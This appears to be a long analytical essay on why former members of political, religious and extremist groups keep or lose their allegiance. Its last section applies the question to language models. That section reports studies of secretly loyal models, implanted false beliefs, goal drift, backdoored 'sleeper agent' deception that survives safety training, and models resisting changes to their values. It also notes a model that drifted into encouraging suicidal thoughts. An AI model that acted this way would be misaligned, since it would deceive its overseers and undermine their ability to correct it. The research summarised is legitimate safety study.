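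Army positions and Allied bargaining determined the border between the two Germanies, so people's opinions about the welfare state had not decided which side they lived on. About three million people left the East before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who disliked an all-providing state may have been the keenest to go. Their departure does not seem to be the only reason for the gap between East and West German opinion, because it should have left the views of those who stayed unchanged. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln followed the same individuals from 1997 to 2002 and found that East Germans had moved towards Western views. This shift accounted for about two-thirds of the narrowing of the gap, and the replacement of old people by young ones accounted for the rest.

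Self-interest also explained about a quarter of the gap, because the East was poorer and received large transfers from the rest of the country.

The forecast has not held up well. When the survey repeated the questions in 2017, the gap had narrowed significantly since 2002 only on support for the unemployed. On support for the sick, it had fallen by 1.5 points in fifteen years, to 9.8 points, and at that rate it would take almost another century to close. Most of the recent narrowing came from younger people replacing older ones. Among people who answered all three times, the gap did not narrow significantly after 2002.

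We would expect rapid change followed by very little if East Germans had held these views with different degrees of conviction. Those who had merely got used to the old arrangements would change their views first, leaving those who believed in them, much as the least attached recruits leave a religious movement first. But mass unemployment in the East after reunification could also have given people new reasons to want a strong state. Because nobody asked these questions before 1997, the survey cannot fully separate the effects of communism from those of its collapse.

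Expecting the state to provide is also different from allegiance to East Germany. In 2018 the survey asked people who had grown up there about their lives under the old government. Those who said that they had joined the protests or opposition movements of 1989 and 1990 had still favoured state provision more than West Germans did in 1997, on four of the five questions. They had helped to bring down the government but kept an expectation that they had acquired under it. People's memories of their own political courage thirty years earlier are not very reliable, but the result makes it hard to attribute the gap between East and West Germans to lingering loyalty.

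Parents also seem to have passed the expectation on. On two of the five questions, young adults born in the 1990s favoured state provision more if at least one parent had lived in East Germany, while being born in the East made no clear difference by itself.

### Reactions that come back

Former members who now reject a group are a harder test of whether what it instilled can last without its support, because many have replaced all their old companions. For *Addicted to Hate*, Simi, Blee and colleagues (2017) interviewed 89 former members of American white supremacist groups, including the Ku Klux Klan, neo-Nazi organisations and racist skinhead gangs. The interviewees had belonged for three to twenty-one years, and the interviews lasted from four to more than eight hours.

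Of the 89, only 15 said leaving had not been hard, 62 described urges to return to hatred or some kind of relapse, and 35 called it an addiction. Most of what they described was brief and unwanted. A man the researchers call Teddy got goose bumps when he saw a swastika in a war film. Brent, who had since married a Black woman, could not stop listening to neo-Nazi rock music, although he no longer shared the thoughts or feelings behind it. Carter said he had learned to hate in less than two years and needed nine to unlearn it. His group had been religious, and for years he avoided the Bible because he could only read it the way the group had taught him.

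Others briefly behaved as they used to. When a restaurant got her order wrong, Bonnie shouted a racial insult at the Mexican employee, said "White power" and gave a Nazi salute on her way out. She was deeply ashamed afterwards. Jackson had been out of the movement for more than fifteen years and was active in civil rights work when he learned that his daughter was seeing a Latino man. He ranted at her about bloodlines until she cried, and took about half an hour to realise what he was doing.

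These episodes resemble Father Vechten's guilt after his release from a Chinese prison. He no longer believed the doctrine but still reacted as it had trained him to. Some of the former white supremacists had learned to manage such reactions. When Darren, a truck driver, caught himself getting angry at Mexican drivers, he told himself "you're not that guy anymore", while Teddy knelt and prayed.

The figure of 62 out of 89 is not a reliable estimate of the usual rate of relapse, because of how Simi and colleagues found their interviewees. They used referrals from other former members, looked for people who had spoken or written publicly about their past, and worked with partner organisations, one of which helps people leave the far right. People who left without much trouble and never mentioned it again would be hard to find by these methods. The researchers also acknowledge that "addiction"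 is a familiar way of explaining bad behaviour that makes it seem less one's own fault. Many people who never joined such a movement also shout racial insults when they lose their tempers, so some of what the interviewees attributed to the movement may have been ordinary prejudice they held before joining.

None of these relapses, including Bonnie's, was a return to the group. Someone who had rejoined for good could not have been in the study, because all the participants considered themselves to have left. If 100 people leave a group and the 30 with the strongest urges go back, interviews with the other 70 will make the urges look weaker than they were. To measure return, researchers would have to follow people from the day they left and count how many rejoined, and when.

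Former members who no longer believe a group's ideas may still return to it if they have no friends or protection outside. A CREST review found that former members of violent groups were at risk of returning when they feared for their safety. Sue, by contrast, still fully believed when she went back to the Jehovah's Witnesses.

### People who used to be religious

People who leave religion are a larger and less selected group. *Religious residue* (2021), by the psychologist Daryl Van Tongeren and colleagues, compared currently religious, formerly religious and never religious people in the United States, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Hong Kong. According to the John Templeton Foundation, the formerly religious occupied a "psychological middle ground" in their moral attitudes, values and behaviour. *No Longer Religious, but Still Spending Money Religiously*, by DeWall and Van Tongeren,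 found a similar pattern in what people preferred to buy, in a set of studies with 2,214 participants.

Former believers can score between believers and the never religious even if their religion had no lasting effect on them. Chen and Streib's surveys found that people who later left their religion were already less religious than those who stayed, years before they left, so they may have been in the middle all along. An average can also combine two quite different groups. If believers score 8 on a scale and the never religious score 2, former believers will average 5 if each has kept half of the old attitude, but also if half have kept all of it and the rest none.

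Observations of the same people over time are more useful. Van Tongeren and his colleagues found that people who gave up their religion were more likely to keep volunteering than to stop. He considers this habit of helping others a lingering effect of religion. Emma Young, writing for the British Psychological Society's research digest, objects that many people who have never been religious also volunteer, and that being a volunteer may be part of someone's identity in its own right. Both could be right about different people. A woman who started at a food bank because her church ran it may stay after she leaves the church only because she likes the work and the other volunteers.

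### Why some teaching lasts

Age is the most obvious difference between the allegiances that lasted and those that did not. Lifton's Western prisoners were adults when the Chinese authorities tried to reform them, and most had dropped the doctrine within a few years of release. The Germans with the lasting excess of anti-Semitism had been children under the Nazis. Those who were already adults in 1933 heard the same speeches and read the same newspapers, but had no comparable excess.

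East Germany complicates this, because the gap with the West was smallest among the youngest people and largest among the oldest. East Germans born after 1975 were 3 to 11 points more likely than West Germans of the same age to favour state provision, but for those born in 1930 or earlier the difference was 21 to 49 points. The oldest group were at least fourteen when the war ended, so communists had not taught them as small children, but they had lived under communism for most of their adult lives. Long enough experience can apparently have the same effect as early teaching, at least on an attitude as practical as who should pay for old age. Early teaching does not guarantee lasting allegiance either, since most of the first children born into the Unification Church have left it.

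Those children differed from the pupils of Nazi schools because hardly anyone outside the Unification Church thought that Sun Myung Moon was the messiah. A German who had learned to distrust Jews could still find people who agreed with him, even after it had become unwise to say so in public. The women who left Bennington as liberals had a milder form of the same advantage. This fits the personal-ties account, in which an attitude lasts as long as a person has company that shares it. The account fits Brent and Jackson less well, since they still had the old reactions after choosing a wife and a cause that contradicted everything they had once stood for. Jackson soon disowned his outburst, though, and Brent still praised the music but did not defend its lyrics.

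It also matters whether a person can act on what he has learned without an organisation. He can dislike his neighbours without belonging to a party, and an East German who wanted generous pensions could vote for them in the new Germany. Obedience is different, because somebody has to give the orders. According to the 2012 working paper, a quarter of Germans still thought highly of Hitler in the 1950s, but they could no longer serve him. Mr Kallmann held self-criticism meetings at home, a practice he had brought back from a Chinese prison, but they ended when his children stopped coming.

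This may make allegiance look less durable than it is. Researchers survey people's opinions but seldom ask whether they would serve again if the old leaders came back. Someone who is still loyal but has no way to act on it would give the same answers as someone who is no longer loyal. Researchers can tell the two apart only if the organisation reappears or the person gets a chance to rejoin it, as the former Nationalist soldiers among the Chinese prisoners in Korea did when they could choose to go to Taiwan. Some of those who went were afraid of what awaited them at home and others were under pressure from fellow prisoners, so not all of them had stayed loyal to the Nationalists. But their conduct while serving in the communist army would not have shown which of them had.

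## Whether leavers' stated reasons show what made them leave

Researchers can count the people who leave a group, but to find out why they left, they usually ask them. A leaver can answer honestly and still be wrong. He may remember the long hours, the leader's lies and his sister's letters without knowing which of them made him leave, or whether he would have left anyway. Every theory of allegiance has leavers whose explanations seem to support it, so judging between the theories depends heavily on how reliable those explanations are.

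### Counting reasons across 114 studies

Windisch and colleagues recorded which causes of exit appeared in 114 studies published between 1970 and 2015. Disillusionment appeared in 58% of the studies of terrorism, 68% of those on cults and social movements, and 57% of those on mainstream religion, but in only 22% of those on street gangs. Family appeared in 78% of the gang studies. Adding up the four categories gives 60 studies that named disillusionment and 57 that named immediate relatives, such as parents and siblings, so neither was clearly more common.

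The review's percentages are shares of studies reporting a cause, not of people who left because of it. Suppose ten studies each include 50 leavers, and three leavers in each study mention a brother or a parent. Relatives then appear in 100% of the studies, although only 6% of the leavers mentioned them. The samples in the review ranged from one person to 48,499, and the reviewers did not weight the studies by quality.

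Disillusionment is also a broad category. The reviewers define it as a consistent mismatch between what members expected and what they found, which is close to low satisfaction in Rusbult's investment model. It covers gang members who made less money than they hoped, members of religious movements who resented doing manual labour for food and shelter, and white supremacists who joined to fight "racial enemies" but found that their own comrades were the main targets of the violence. A communist who learned the truth about Stalin would fit too. A high count for disillusionment therefore does not favour the belief account over the accounts based on ties or a bargain.

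One finding in the review relies less on leavers' own explanations. In the studies of mainstream religion, children tended to stop going to church when their parents stopped, but a change in the parents' values made little difference. This fits the view that people leave because of social ties better than the view that they leave because of beliefs, though a child whose parents stay at home may also have no way of getting to church.

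### Terrorists' memoirs

Terrorists are hard to interview because they belong to secret organisations and break the law. Altier, Horgan and Thoroughgood (2012) therefore recommended studying their autobiographies. Since most memoirs cover the writer's whole life, a researcher can note events such as a marriage or a quarrel with a commander even if the writer does not give them as reasons for leaving.

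*Why they leave* (2017), by Altier and three colleagues, analysed the reasons for leaving terrorist groups given in 87 autobiographies. According to Peace Science Digest's *Reasons for Leaving Terrorist Organizations*, the books appeared between 1912 and 2011 and described 170 occasions on which someone stopped taking part for a sustained period. The memoirists cited push factors more often than pull factors as having played a large role. The main push factors were disillusionment with the group's strategy or actions, disagreements with leaders or comrades, dissatisfaction with daily tasks, and burnout. Loss of faith in the ideology played a part in 29% of decisions to leave, and fear of becoming a victim of violence was among the factors they cited least.

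Anja Dalgaard-Nielsen reviewed case studies of once-dedicated extremists, and the first pattern she identifies is loss of faith in the militant narrative. Her finding and that of the study of memoirs conflict less than they appear to. The memoirs came from people in all kinds of roles, including lookouts and propagandists, some of whom may never have believed very firmly and so had little faith to lose. Dalgaard-Nielsen also counts giving up the idea that violence is liberating as a loss of faith, whereas the study of memoirs has a separate category for disillusionment with the group's strategy or actions. A man who wrote that the bombings had achieved nothing could fit either category.

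The study of memoirs also tried to compare leaving with staying. It had no sample of contented members, so it compared people who had chosen to leave with people who had been forced out, who can roughly stand in for members who would have stayed. Certain push factors made it more likely that an exit was voluntary, while pull factors had no significant relationship with it. This is better evidence than a list of reasons because it gives some idea of how common the same disappointments were among people who had not chosen to leave.

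But the stand-in is imperfect, because a man who was arrested may already have been planning to leave. Writers also know how their story ends. Someone who walked out has to explain why, and his disappointments are part of that explanation, whereas someone who was arrested can simply describe the arrest. Two men with the same disappointments could therefore leave different records of them.

The order of events is also unclear from the memoirs. People who were less committed to the ideology when they left were more likely to mention a pull factor, such as a job or a marriage. Weak commitment may have made them more open to a job or marriage, or the job or marriage may have weakened their commitment.

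### Bad food or broken promises

Researchers on cults disagree about whether leavers object more to how a group treats them or to its deceit and inconsistency. Beckford interviewed 26 former members of the Unification Church, mostly in Britain, and 13 of their close relatives. The leavers complained about exhaustion, poor diet, constant fund-raising, and rigid leaders who lived in comfort. Changes of belief mattered less. Most leavers had long had doubts, which they usually suppressed, but they tended to leave impulsively, after a chance conversation, a bout of homesickness or an unfamiliar taste of freedom. Such a person could truthfully give doubts, food or homesickness as the reason for leaving.

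One of the studies that Windisch and colleagues reviewed, by the Spanish psychologist Carmen Almendros and three colleagues in 2009, provides contrary evidence. They surveyed 101 people in Spain who considered themselves former members of abusive groups, 27 groups in all. Respondents rated ten possible reasons for leaving from 0 to 5. Reasons to do with disillusionment averaged 3.4. These were disappointment with the leader or group, contradictions between doctrine and practice, deceit and failed predictions. Reasons to do with rules, restrictions and exploitation averaged 2.5. Action by family or friends averaged 2.0, but responses were split, with 42% saying it had played no part and 25% saying it had been completely important.

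Almendros's respondents had belonged for almost ten years on average, while most British recruits to the Unification Church left within a year. Bad food may drive out a newcomer, but someone who has put up with it for ten years probably leaves for another reason. The methods also differed. Beckford's informants could give any reason, whereas the ten reasons on the Spanish questionnaire did not include diet, tiredness, homesickness or quarrels with other members.

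Some of the disagreement is only about labels. A member who resents his leader for living in comfort while preaching sacrifice is complaining about how he is treated, and has also noticed that the leader's practice contradicts the doctrine. This resentment counts as a social reason in Beckford's findings and would count as disillusionment on the Spanish scale. Neither label implies that he had stopped believing the doctrine.

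### How explanations change after an exit

A leaver's later life can change how he remembers his reasons for leaving. If he now works as a biologist, he may remember his doubts about creation more vividly than his loneliness, because the doubts help explain how he became a biologist.

Some evidence suggests that leavers' stories are at least stable. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki compared 105 former members of new religious communities with 176 believers and 109 people from non-religious communes. The former members' answers were no less consistent than the others'. Fifty of Almendros's respondents rated the abuse in their old group a second time, on average fifteen months after the first, and their scores changed little. But her respondents had been out for more than six years on average. If their new lives had altered their memories, most of the change had probably happened before they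 first rated the abuse, and an inaccurate story can stay the same for decades.

How people left and whom they met afterwards can also influence what they say. Of the 45 voluntary leavers in Wright's study, 67% chose "wiser for the experience" to describe how they felt, and only 9% said they felt duped or brainwashed. Introvigne, an Italian sociologist, says research shows that people who left after a successful deprogramming are much more likely to become militant opponents, perhaps because they adopt the deprogrammer's view of the group.

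Almendros and her colleagues tested whether outside advice led former members to report more abuse, and found no such effect. People who had left unaided gave the same average rating of abuse, 102.5 on a scale from 28 to 140, as people who had left after advice from relatives, friends or professionals. Contact with an organisation that helps former cult members made no clear difference either. This is useful evidence against dismissing the accounts of everyone who has had counselling. But only 24 people were in the counselled group, and by a rough calculation from the published figures, the study could have missed a true difference of up to nine points. None of the respondents had been forcibly deprogrammed. All of them already regarded their old group as abusive, so neither group included people who had left on good terms.

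The third problem would remain even if every leaver had a perfect memory. Members who stayed may have had the same doubts. Take two hypothetical movements in which 60% of leavers say, truthfully, that they had become disillusioned:

| | Movement A | Movement B |
|---|---|---|
| Members at the start of the year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Members who left | 100 | 100 |
| Leavers who were disillusioned | 60 | 60 |
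| Stayers who were disillusioned | 540 | 90 |
| Chance of leaving if disillusioned | 60 ÷ 600 = 10% | 60 ÷ 150 = 40% |
| Chance of leaving if not | 40 ÷ 400 = 10% | 40 ÷ 850 ≈ 5% |

Disillusioned members were no more likely than other members to leave movement A, but more than eight times as likely to leave movement B. Interviews with leavers would give identical results in both movements, because the two differ only in the row about people who stayed.

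Neither Beckford nor Almendros gives figures for active members whose beliefs had changed. Windisch and colleagues excluded studies of such members.

### The dispute over hostile former members

Former members who campaign against their old group get more attention than other leavers, but Chryssides's *Moving Out* describes such "career apostates" as one of several types of ex-member. Sociologists have argued since the late 1970s about whether to trust these campaigners.

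In his 1994 paper *Apostates and New Religious Movements*, the Oxford sociologist Bryan Wilson argues that neither researchers nor courts can readily treat an apostate as reliable. He reasons that someone who suddenly joined a movement, and then just as suddenly condemned it, has to explain both decisions. Saying that the movement tricked or pressured them explains both and leaves them blameless. Newspapers want such stories, which gives apostates a reason to rehearse and embellish their own. Wilson's example is Maria Monk, whose widely publicised account of convent life turned out to be largely fictional.

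Kent and Swanson (2017), in *The History of Credibility Attacks Against Former Cult Members*, call it antiscientific to refuse to use any testimony from former members, and object that some researchers rejected these claims even when other sources had confirmed them. They checked Wilson's view against two court cases between former and current members of controversial groups, and found that most of what the former members said was credible, while current members often lied. They trace the sociologists' idea of the apostate to the German philosopher Max Scheler. In 1915 Scheler described the apostate as a man who takes revenge on his own spiritual past, but he did not say whether such a man's accusations were false.

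Introvigne objects that hostile leavers are unrepresentative. In 1999 he sent anonymous questionnaires to former members of New Acropolis, an esoteric movement in France, and received 120 replies. He classed 11.7% of the respondents as apostates, meaning militant opponents, and 71.6% as ordinary leavers who had moved on. People who are still angry may be more or less likely than others to reply, so the true share of apostates could be higher or lower.

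Both sides have relevant connections. Wilson testified as an expert witness on sects in several countries. Freedom Publishing issued his paper from a Hollywood Boulevard address that the Church of Scientology uses for its offices. Introvigne founded CESNUR, a network of scholars of new religions, and has been a European representative against religious discrimination. Kent and Swanson first presented their work at a conference of FECRIS, a European federation of centres that gather information on sects. They published it in the journal of the International Cultic Studies Association, which Almendros co-edits. The journal's editorial board also includes Barker, who founded the information service Inform because she thought the movements, their opponents and the media all gave selective pictures.

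Kent and Swanson are right that a motive to exaggerate is a reason to check a claim rather than dismiss it, and current members have motives too. But two court cases cannot show how reliable former members usually are. Introvigne's survey measures how common hostility is among former members, and a hostile account can be true even if few of them are hostile. Proving an accusation also wouldn't show that it made the person leave. A woman could prove in court that her leader had stolen from his followers, and sincerely believe she left because of it, even though she would have stayed if her sister had not left first.

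### Comparisons that do not depend on the leaver's explanation

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by studying people's circumstances instead of their stated reasons. Altier, Boyle and Horgan (2022), in *Terrorist Transformations*, used memoirs and interviews to compare people in different roles inside terrorist groups. They found that conflict between roles and strain within a role made leaving more likely. Altier adds that leaders and members who carried out violence found it harder to leave than those in supporting roles. She offers two explanations, both of which belong to the bargain account. These people may have already invested more in the group, or they may have had fewer opportunities outside it.

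She also reports that, in the short term, people were more likely to return to terrorism if they were young, were deeply committed to the ideology or had kept in touch with people who were still involved. Returning is an action, so it is better evidence of a remaining allegiance than a person's opinion of why he left, although researchers may still have to rely on what he says to learn how committed he was. The result supports the accounts based on belief and on ties about equally, and suggests that giving up only the belief or only the ties may not be enough to keep someone out.

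To separate the causes of a first exit, researchers would need to question new members every month about their beliefs, friendships and prospects elsewhere. If 3% left each month, as Barker's figures for the Unification Church imply, about 120 of 400 recruits would leave within a year. The researchers could then see what had changed before each departure, and whether the same thing had happened to those who stayed. Existing studies have only parts of this design. Wright questioned both current members and leavers, but reached the leavers only after they had left. Chen and Streib measured belief before people left religion, but about eight years before they left.

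Even monthly surveys would not fully separate the causes, because a quarrel with a friend could weaken someone's belief and also make him leave for other reasons. The most convincing evidence would come from cases where one condition changes for reasons unrelated to what members think. The hills that blocked radio appeals to fighters in central Africa created nearly this kind of case, but the appeals mixed facts with promises and family feeling.

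Members also have reasons to conceal doubt while they still belong. Someone who expects his family to shun him if the elders hear of his doubts is unlikely to record them, even on a confidential questionnaire. Researchers would therefore need to track members' behavior too, such as how often they attend, how much time they spend with outsiders and whether they have started looking for another job.

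## Whether the same triggers act on trained language models

Researchers can rarely change only one condition when they study people who leave a group. They can do this with a language model by running it twice, adding a new argument or a new companion to only one run, and comparing the results. This method also doesn't rely on anyone remembering why they changed their mind. It is less clear whether a model has anything like an allegiance to lose.

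### How developers train a disposition

Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous amount of text, adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next word well. A pretrained model has no settled character and can continue a sermon as readily as a spy's confession. Developers then train it to write as one character, a helpful AI assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual methods: fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples; rewarding the kind of answer that people have rated highly; and training the model to follow a written specification of how it should behave.

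AI companies also use "character training" to give the assistant traits such as curiosity, but they do not publish the full details. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, built a public version with three stages:

1. The researchers write a "constitution" of about ten statements in the first person. One for a humorous character says that it is not afraid to tease people gently.
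2. A second model answers a set of questions with the constitution in front of it, while the model in training answers the same questions without it. Training then makes the first kind of answer more likely and the second kind less likely.
3. The model in training writes descriptions of its own character and holds conversations with itself. The researchers fine-tune it on 12,000 of these texts.

The last stage resembles the written self-criticism of thought reform, but fine-tuning changes a model's weights directly, with or without any dissonance to resolve.

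Maiya and colleagues trained three small models to take on eleven characters, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and one that hides bad advice behind a helpful manner. The trained characters held up better against prompts designed to break them than characters created with instructions alone.

These behaviors do not amount to allegiance. A sarcastic model is not thereby loyal to anyone, and a model trained to follow instructions will follow them for one company and then for its competitor. Human allegiance has three parts: belief, felt loyalty and conduct. In a model, researchers can observe conduct and some of the internal activity that produces it. In these experiments, to "believe" something means only to act as if it were true.

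### Loyalty to a particular principal

Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, describe something closer to an allegiance. They call a model secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the "principal", and nobody has disclosed this to its operators, auditors or users. The principal might be a foreign state or an executive at the company that built the model. They use "principal" more narrowly than usual, since the word normally means whomever an agent is supposed to serve.

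The online summary *A research agenda for secret loyalties* adds that somebody must have caused the loyalty on purpose. This requirement makes it an instilled allegiance in the sense used for human groups and excludes accidental loyalties. In July 2025, for example, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's information about who had made it. If so, it was not a secret loyalty under the fuller definition, although a deliberately instilled loyalty could have produced the same answers.

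Secret loyalties vary in when they operate and what they lead a model to do. At one extreme, a particular word triggers a fixed action. At the other, the model treats every conversation as a possible opportunity and chooses whatever action would most help the principal. Only the second kind is much like the loyalty of Kim Philby, who spent decades judging for himself what would be useful to Moscow. Lamerton and Roger have trained small models to favour a principal under specific conditions. The research agenda leaves open whether current methods can produce the broader kind.

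One way to distinguish loyalty from general obedience is to change the name of the principal. If a model gives extra weight to a minister's interests, and does the same for any other minister named in his place, it is deferring to the office. The agenda proposes such comparisons to test whether one actor influences a model's actions in a way that similar actors do not.

Other researchers study loyalty that everyone knows about, such as that of an AI agent negotiating for a customer. *Loyal Agents* (2026) defines it as "constrained helpfulness, not refusal", because an agent that withholds everything protects its principal's secrets but fails to do the job. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tested 13 models while another party pushed back, and found that some refused selectively while others refused far too much. Every remedy tested either reduced leaks but increased refusals, or reduced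 refusals but increased leaks. Keeping secrets is therefore weak evidence that an agent is loyal.

### Arguing with an implanted fact

If allegiance rests on belief, new information should weaken it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in models and then tried to dislodge them, though they did not test allegiances. The 24 facts ranged from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They implanted the facts in three ways: stating them in the prompt, editing particular weights, and fine-tuning the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, that treated the fact as true.

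One of the false facts was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when they usually use 350°F. To see whether a fact affected related work, the researchers asked the model to write software for an oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They tested resistance to challenge by telling the model that somebody had just trained it on something false, by asking it to find errors in a text containing the false fact, and by having a second model argue against the fact for four turns. They also used probes, which are simple classifiers meant to distinguish true statements from false ones based on a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text.

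| How the fact got in | Use in related tasks | Resistance to challenge | Resemblance to true facts inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement in the prompt | Good, except for absurd facts | Poor | Good on an ordinary probe, poor on a stricter one |
| Editing of particular weights | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Fine-tuning on documents | Good, weaker for absurd facts | Good, except for absurd facts | Good on an ordinary probe; only the most plausible facts passed the stricter one |

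In the debates, the fine-tuned models often tried to persuade their opponent, citing details from the invented documents. More time to reason made little difference. When Slocum and colleagues had a reasoning model generate up to about 1,200 tokens (words or parts of words) before answering, it rarely changed the view it had reached early in its reasoning.

A model could also use a false belief in one test and reject it in another. The model fine-tuned on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The physics answers alone would have made the belief seem much firmer than it was.

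Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make facts in the prompt as durable as facts in the weights. They fine-tuned a small model on documents about thousands of false facts, placing each document after a prompt that stated its fact. Then they gave the model new false facts in the prompt. On simple questions, the model acted on the new fact without citing the prompt as its source in 9% of answers before this training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

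Even so, when a user asked whether the model was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed, it retracted these facts more often than models fine-tuned on a single fact did. A further round of training narrowed the difference, but it rewarded the same behaviour that the researchers were using to measure belief, and they warn that this makes the measure harder to trust. Fine-tuning on a single fact, however, left models worse at telling real things from invented ones.

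These results suggest that it is hard to argue a model out of what it learned in training, unless the training contradicted basic knowledge. Even a successful argument would normally last for only one conversation, because it becomes part of the text the model is responding to but doesn't change the weights. The model would give the next user the original fact again. Dorothy Martin's followers, by contrast, had to go on living with the knowledge that the flood had not come.

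Slocum and colleagues implanted isolated facts, and they note that values may behave differently. A model could learn that its principal had lied about his finances and still put his interests first. Neither study tested whether correcting a model's belief about someone changes how it serves him.

### Pressure to change goals

The bargain account predicts that an agent will change its conduct when the terms change. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, came close to testing this with a simulated investment firm. They made a model the firm's portfolio manager and used its system prompt, the standing instructions an operator writes before a model starts work, to give it the goal of either maximising profits or minimising carbon emissions. The model then received news of competitors doing better and emails from unhappy investors, all of which favoured the other goal but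 contained no order to adopt it.

They measured goal drift as

drift = share of the budget invested as instructed without pressure − the same share under pressure

so that a fall from 80% to 60% scores 0.2. With a plain statement of the goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when told to pursue profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when told to cut emissions. A more emphatic prompt, which told the agent to pursue its one goal and ignore the other, greatly reduced the drift. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored above 0.9 with the plain profit instruction, but with an emphatic prompt it kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens.

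The emails worked best when they appealed to the model's earlier training. An email explaining how a change of strategy would help pension funds had more effect than a blunt demand. Developers had trained these models to be helpful long before anyone gave them a portfolio to manage, so the email appealed to an older disposition that conflicted with a newer instruction. Similarly, Ignace Reiss's communism had turned him against Stalin's intelligence service.

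Arike and colleagues also told agents to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. Most agents did worse afterwards the longer the temporary phase lasted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of trading, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs. Agents were more likely to keep the old shares than to buy more of them.

The researchers' further tests suggest that agents kept their old shares because they were continuing the pattern in the record. This is a simpler explanation than the one their behavior resembles, a member's inability to write off what he has sacrificed. When the researchers replaced the temporary phase with a meaningless message of the same length, there was little drift. When they instead filled the record with nonsense replies that appeared to come from the agent, drift increased with the number of replies.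 However, most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

Newer models drift less. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Apart from GPT-4o mini, which they included for comparison, every model kept to the profit goal through 30 rounds of pressure with only minor fluctuations. They also found that some apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini stopped drifting in one test once they specified in the prompt that the budget included shares the firm already owned.

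None of these agents stood to gain anything by changing goals, so the experiments are better evidence about persuasion than about incentives. Developers do use rewards in training, but a training reward is a score used to adjust the model's weights, and the adjustment works whether or not the model wants the reward. The closest case to a bargain would be a model that behaved differently because of how it expected training to change it. Arike and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Greenblatt and others in which models sometimes tried to prevent developers from changing their values, though no prompt told them to. Such a model would resemble the people in Kuran's theory who hide their preferences to avoid a penalty, and its good behaviour during training would be poor evidence of how it would behave later.

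### What later training leaves in place

A 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, usually called "Sleeper Agents", is the best-known evidence that an instilled disposition can survive further training. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) recounts that the researchers trained models to behave deceptively when a particular cue was present, then applied the standard safety training of the time. The behaviour survived, and training aimed directly at it made it harder to see without removing it.

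One reason why a conditional behaviour might survive is that training corrects only what a model does during training. Suppose a disposition shows itself in one situation in a million, and later training uses 100,000 randomly chosen situations. The chance that it never shows itself at all is

(1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

In nine cases out of ten, the training would have had nothing to correct. This cannot fully explain the 2024 result, because some of the training in that study targeted the deception itself.

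*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* treats the result as a lower bound, arguing that unplanned deception should be even harder to remove than deception that researchers trained in deliberately. That does not follow, because Hubinger and colleagues built the behaviour to depend on a cue, whereas an unplanned tendency might appear in ordinary conversations, where developers could find and correct it.

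More recent work shows that direct retraining can easily replace a character. Maiya and colleagues started with models from three companies, each already trained as an assistant. To measure a model's preferences, they repeatedly offered it two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", told it to adopt one without saying which, and had another model judge which it had chosen. From 25,000 such choices they ranked about 150 traits. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before retraining to 0.87 after the same character training, so their companies' earlier training mattered much less. But even the largest model was small by current standards, and most of the characters were styles of conversation, which may be easier to replace than a commitment to serve somebody.

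When Slocum and colleagues implanted facts by fine-tuning models on documents, the training overrode what a model had learned about a recent event much more reliably than what it had learned about gravity, which a vast amount of its pretraining text supports. Similarly, Nazi teaching in Germany had more effect where it agreed with older prejudices. The assistant character may also last partly because it builds on helpful human types that were already in the pretraining text. When Lu and colleagues pushed the activations of pretrained models in the direction they associate with the assistant, the models wrote more like therapists and consultants.

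Training a model is much closer to the irresistible indoctrination of the remade-mind account than anything that happened in a Chinese prison. When a reader asked whether somebody could brainwash an AI agent into changing its loyalty, one of Kwon's co-authors replied that he was not certain but thought it possible, at least in the near term. Whether retraining can reverse such a change depends on what the people doing it know. The research agenda lists removing a loyalty without knowing what activates it as an open problem.

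### Conversation and company

A model's character can also change within a single conversation, without any change to its weights. To measure this, Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded their average activations in each. The roles differed mainly in how much they resembled the default assistant. Lu and colleagues defined the "Assistant Axis" as the assistant's average activations minus the average for the other roles, and used it to track how far a model moved from its trained character during a conversation.

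The users were other AI models playing people with a range of problems and interests. In 100 conversations on each of four subjects, the models stayed close to the assistant persona when helping with code or editing text. They moved well away from it when a user described emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, a model ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts.

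Little of this drift was gradual. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position on the axis depends mostly on the user's most recent message and much less on its earlier position. The content of that message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. A recruit to a religious movement takes months to lose touch with his old friends, whereas a model that has drifted while discussing its own consciousness might return to the assistant persona as soon as the user asks about a spreadsheet. The researchers note, however, that each message also depends on what came before it.

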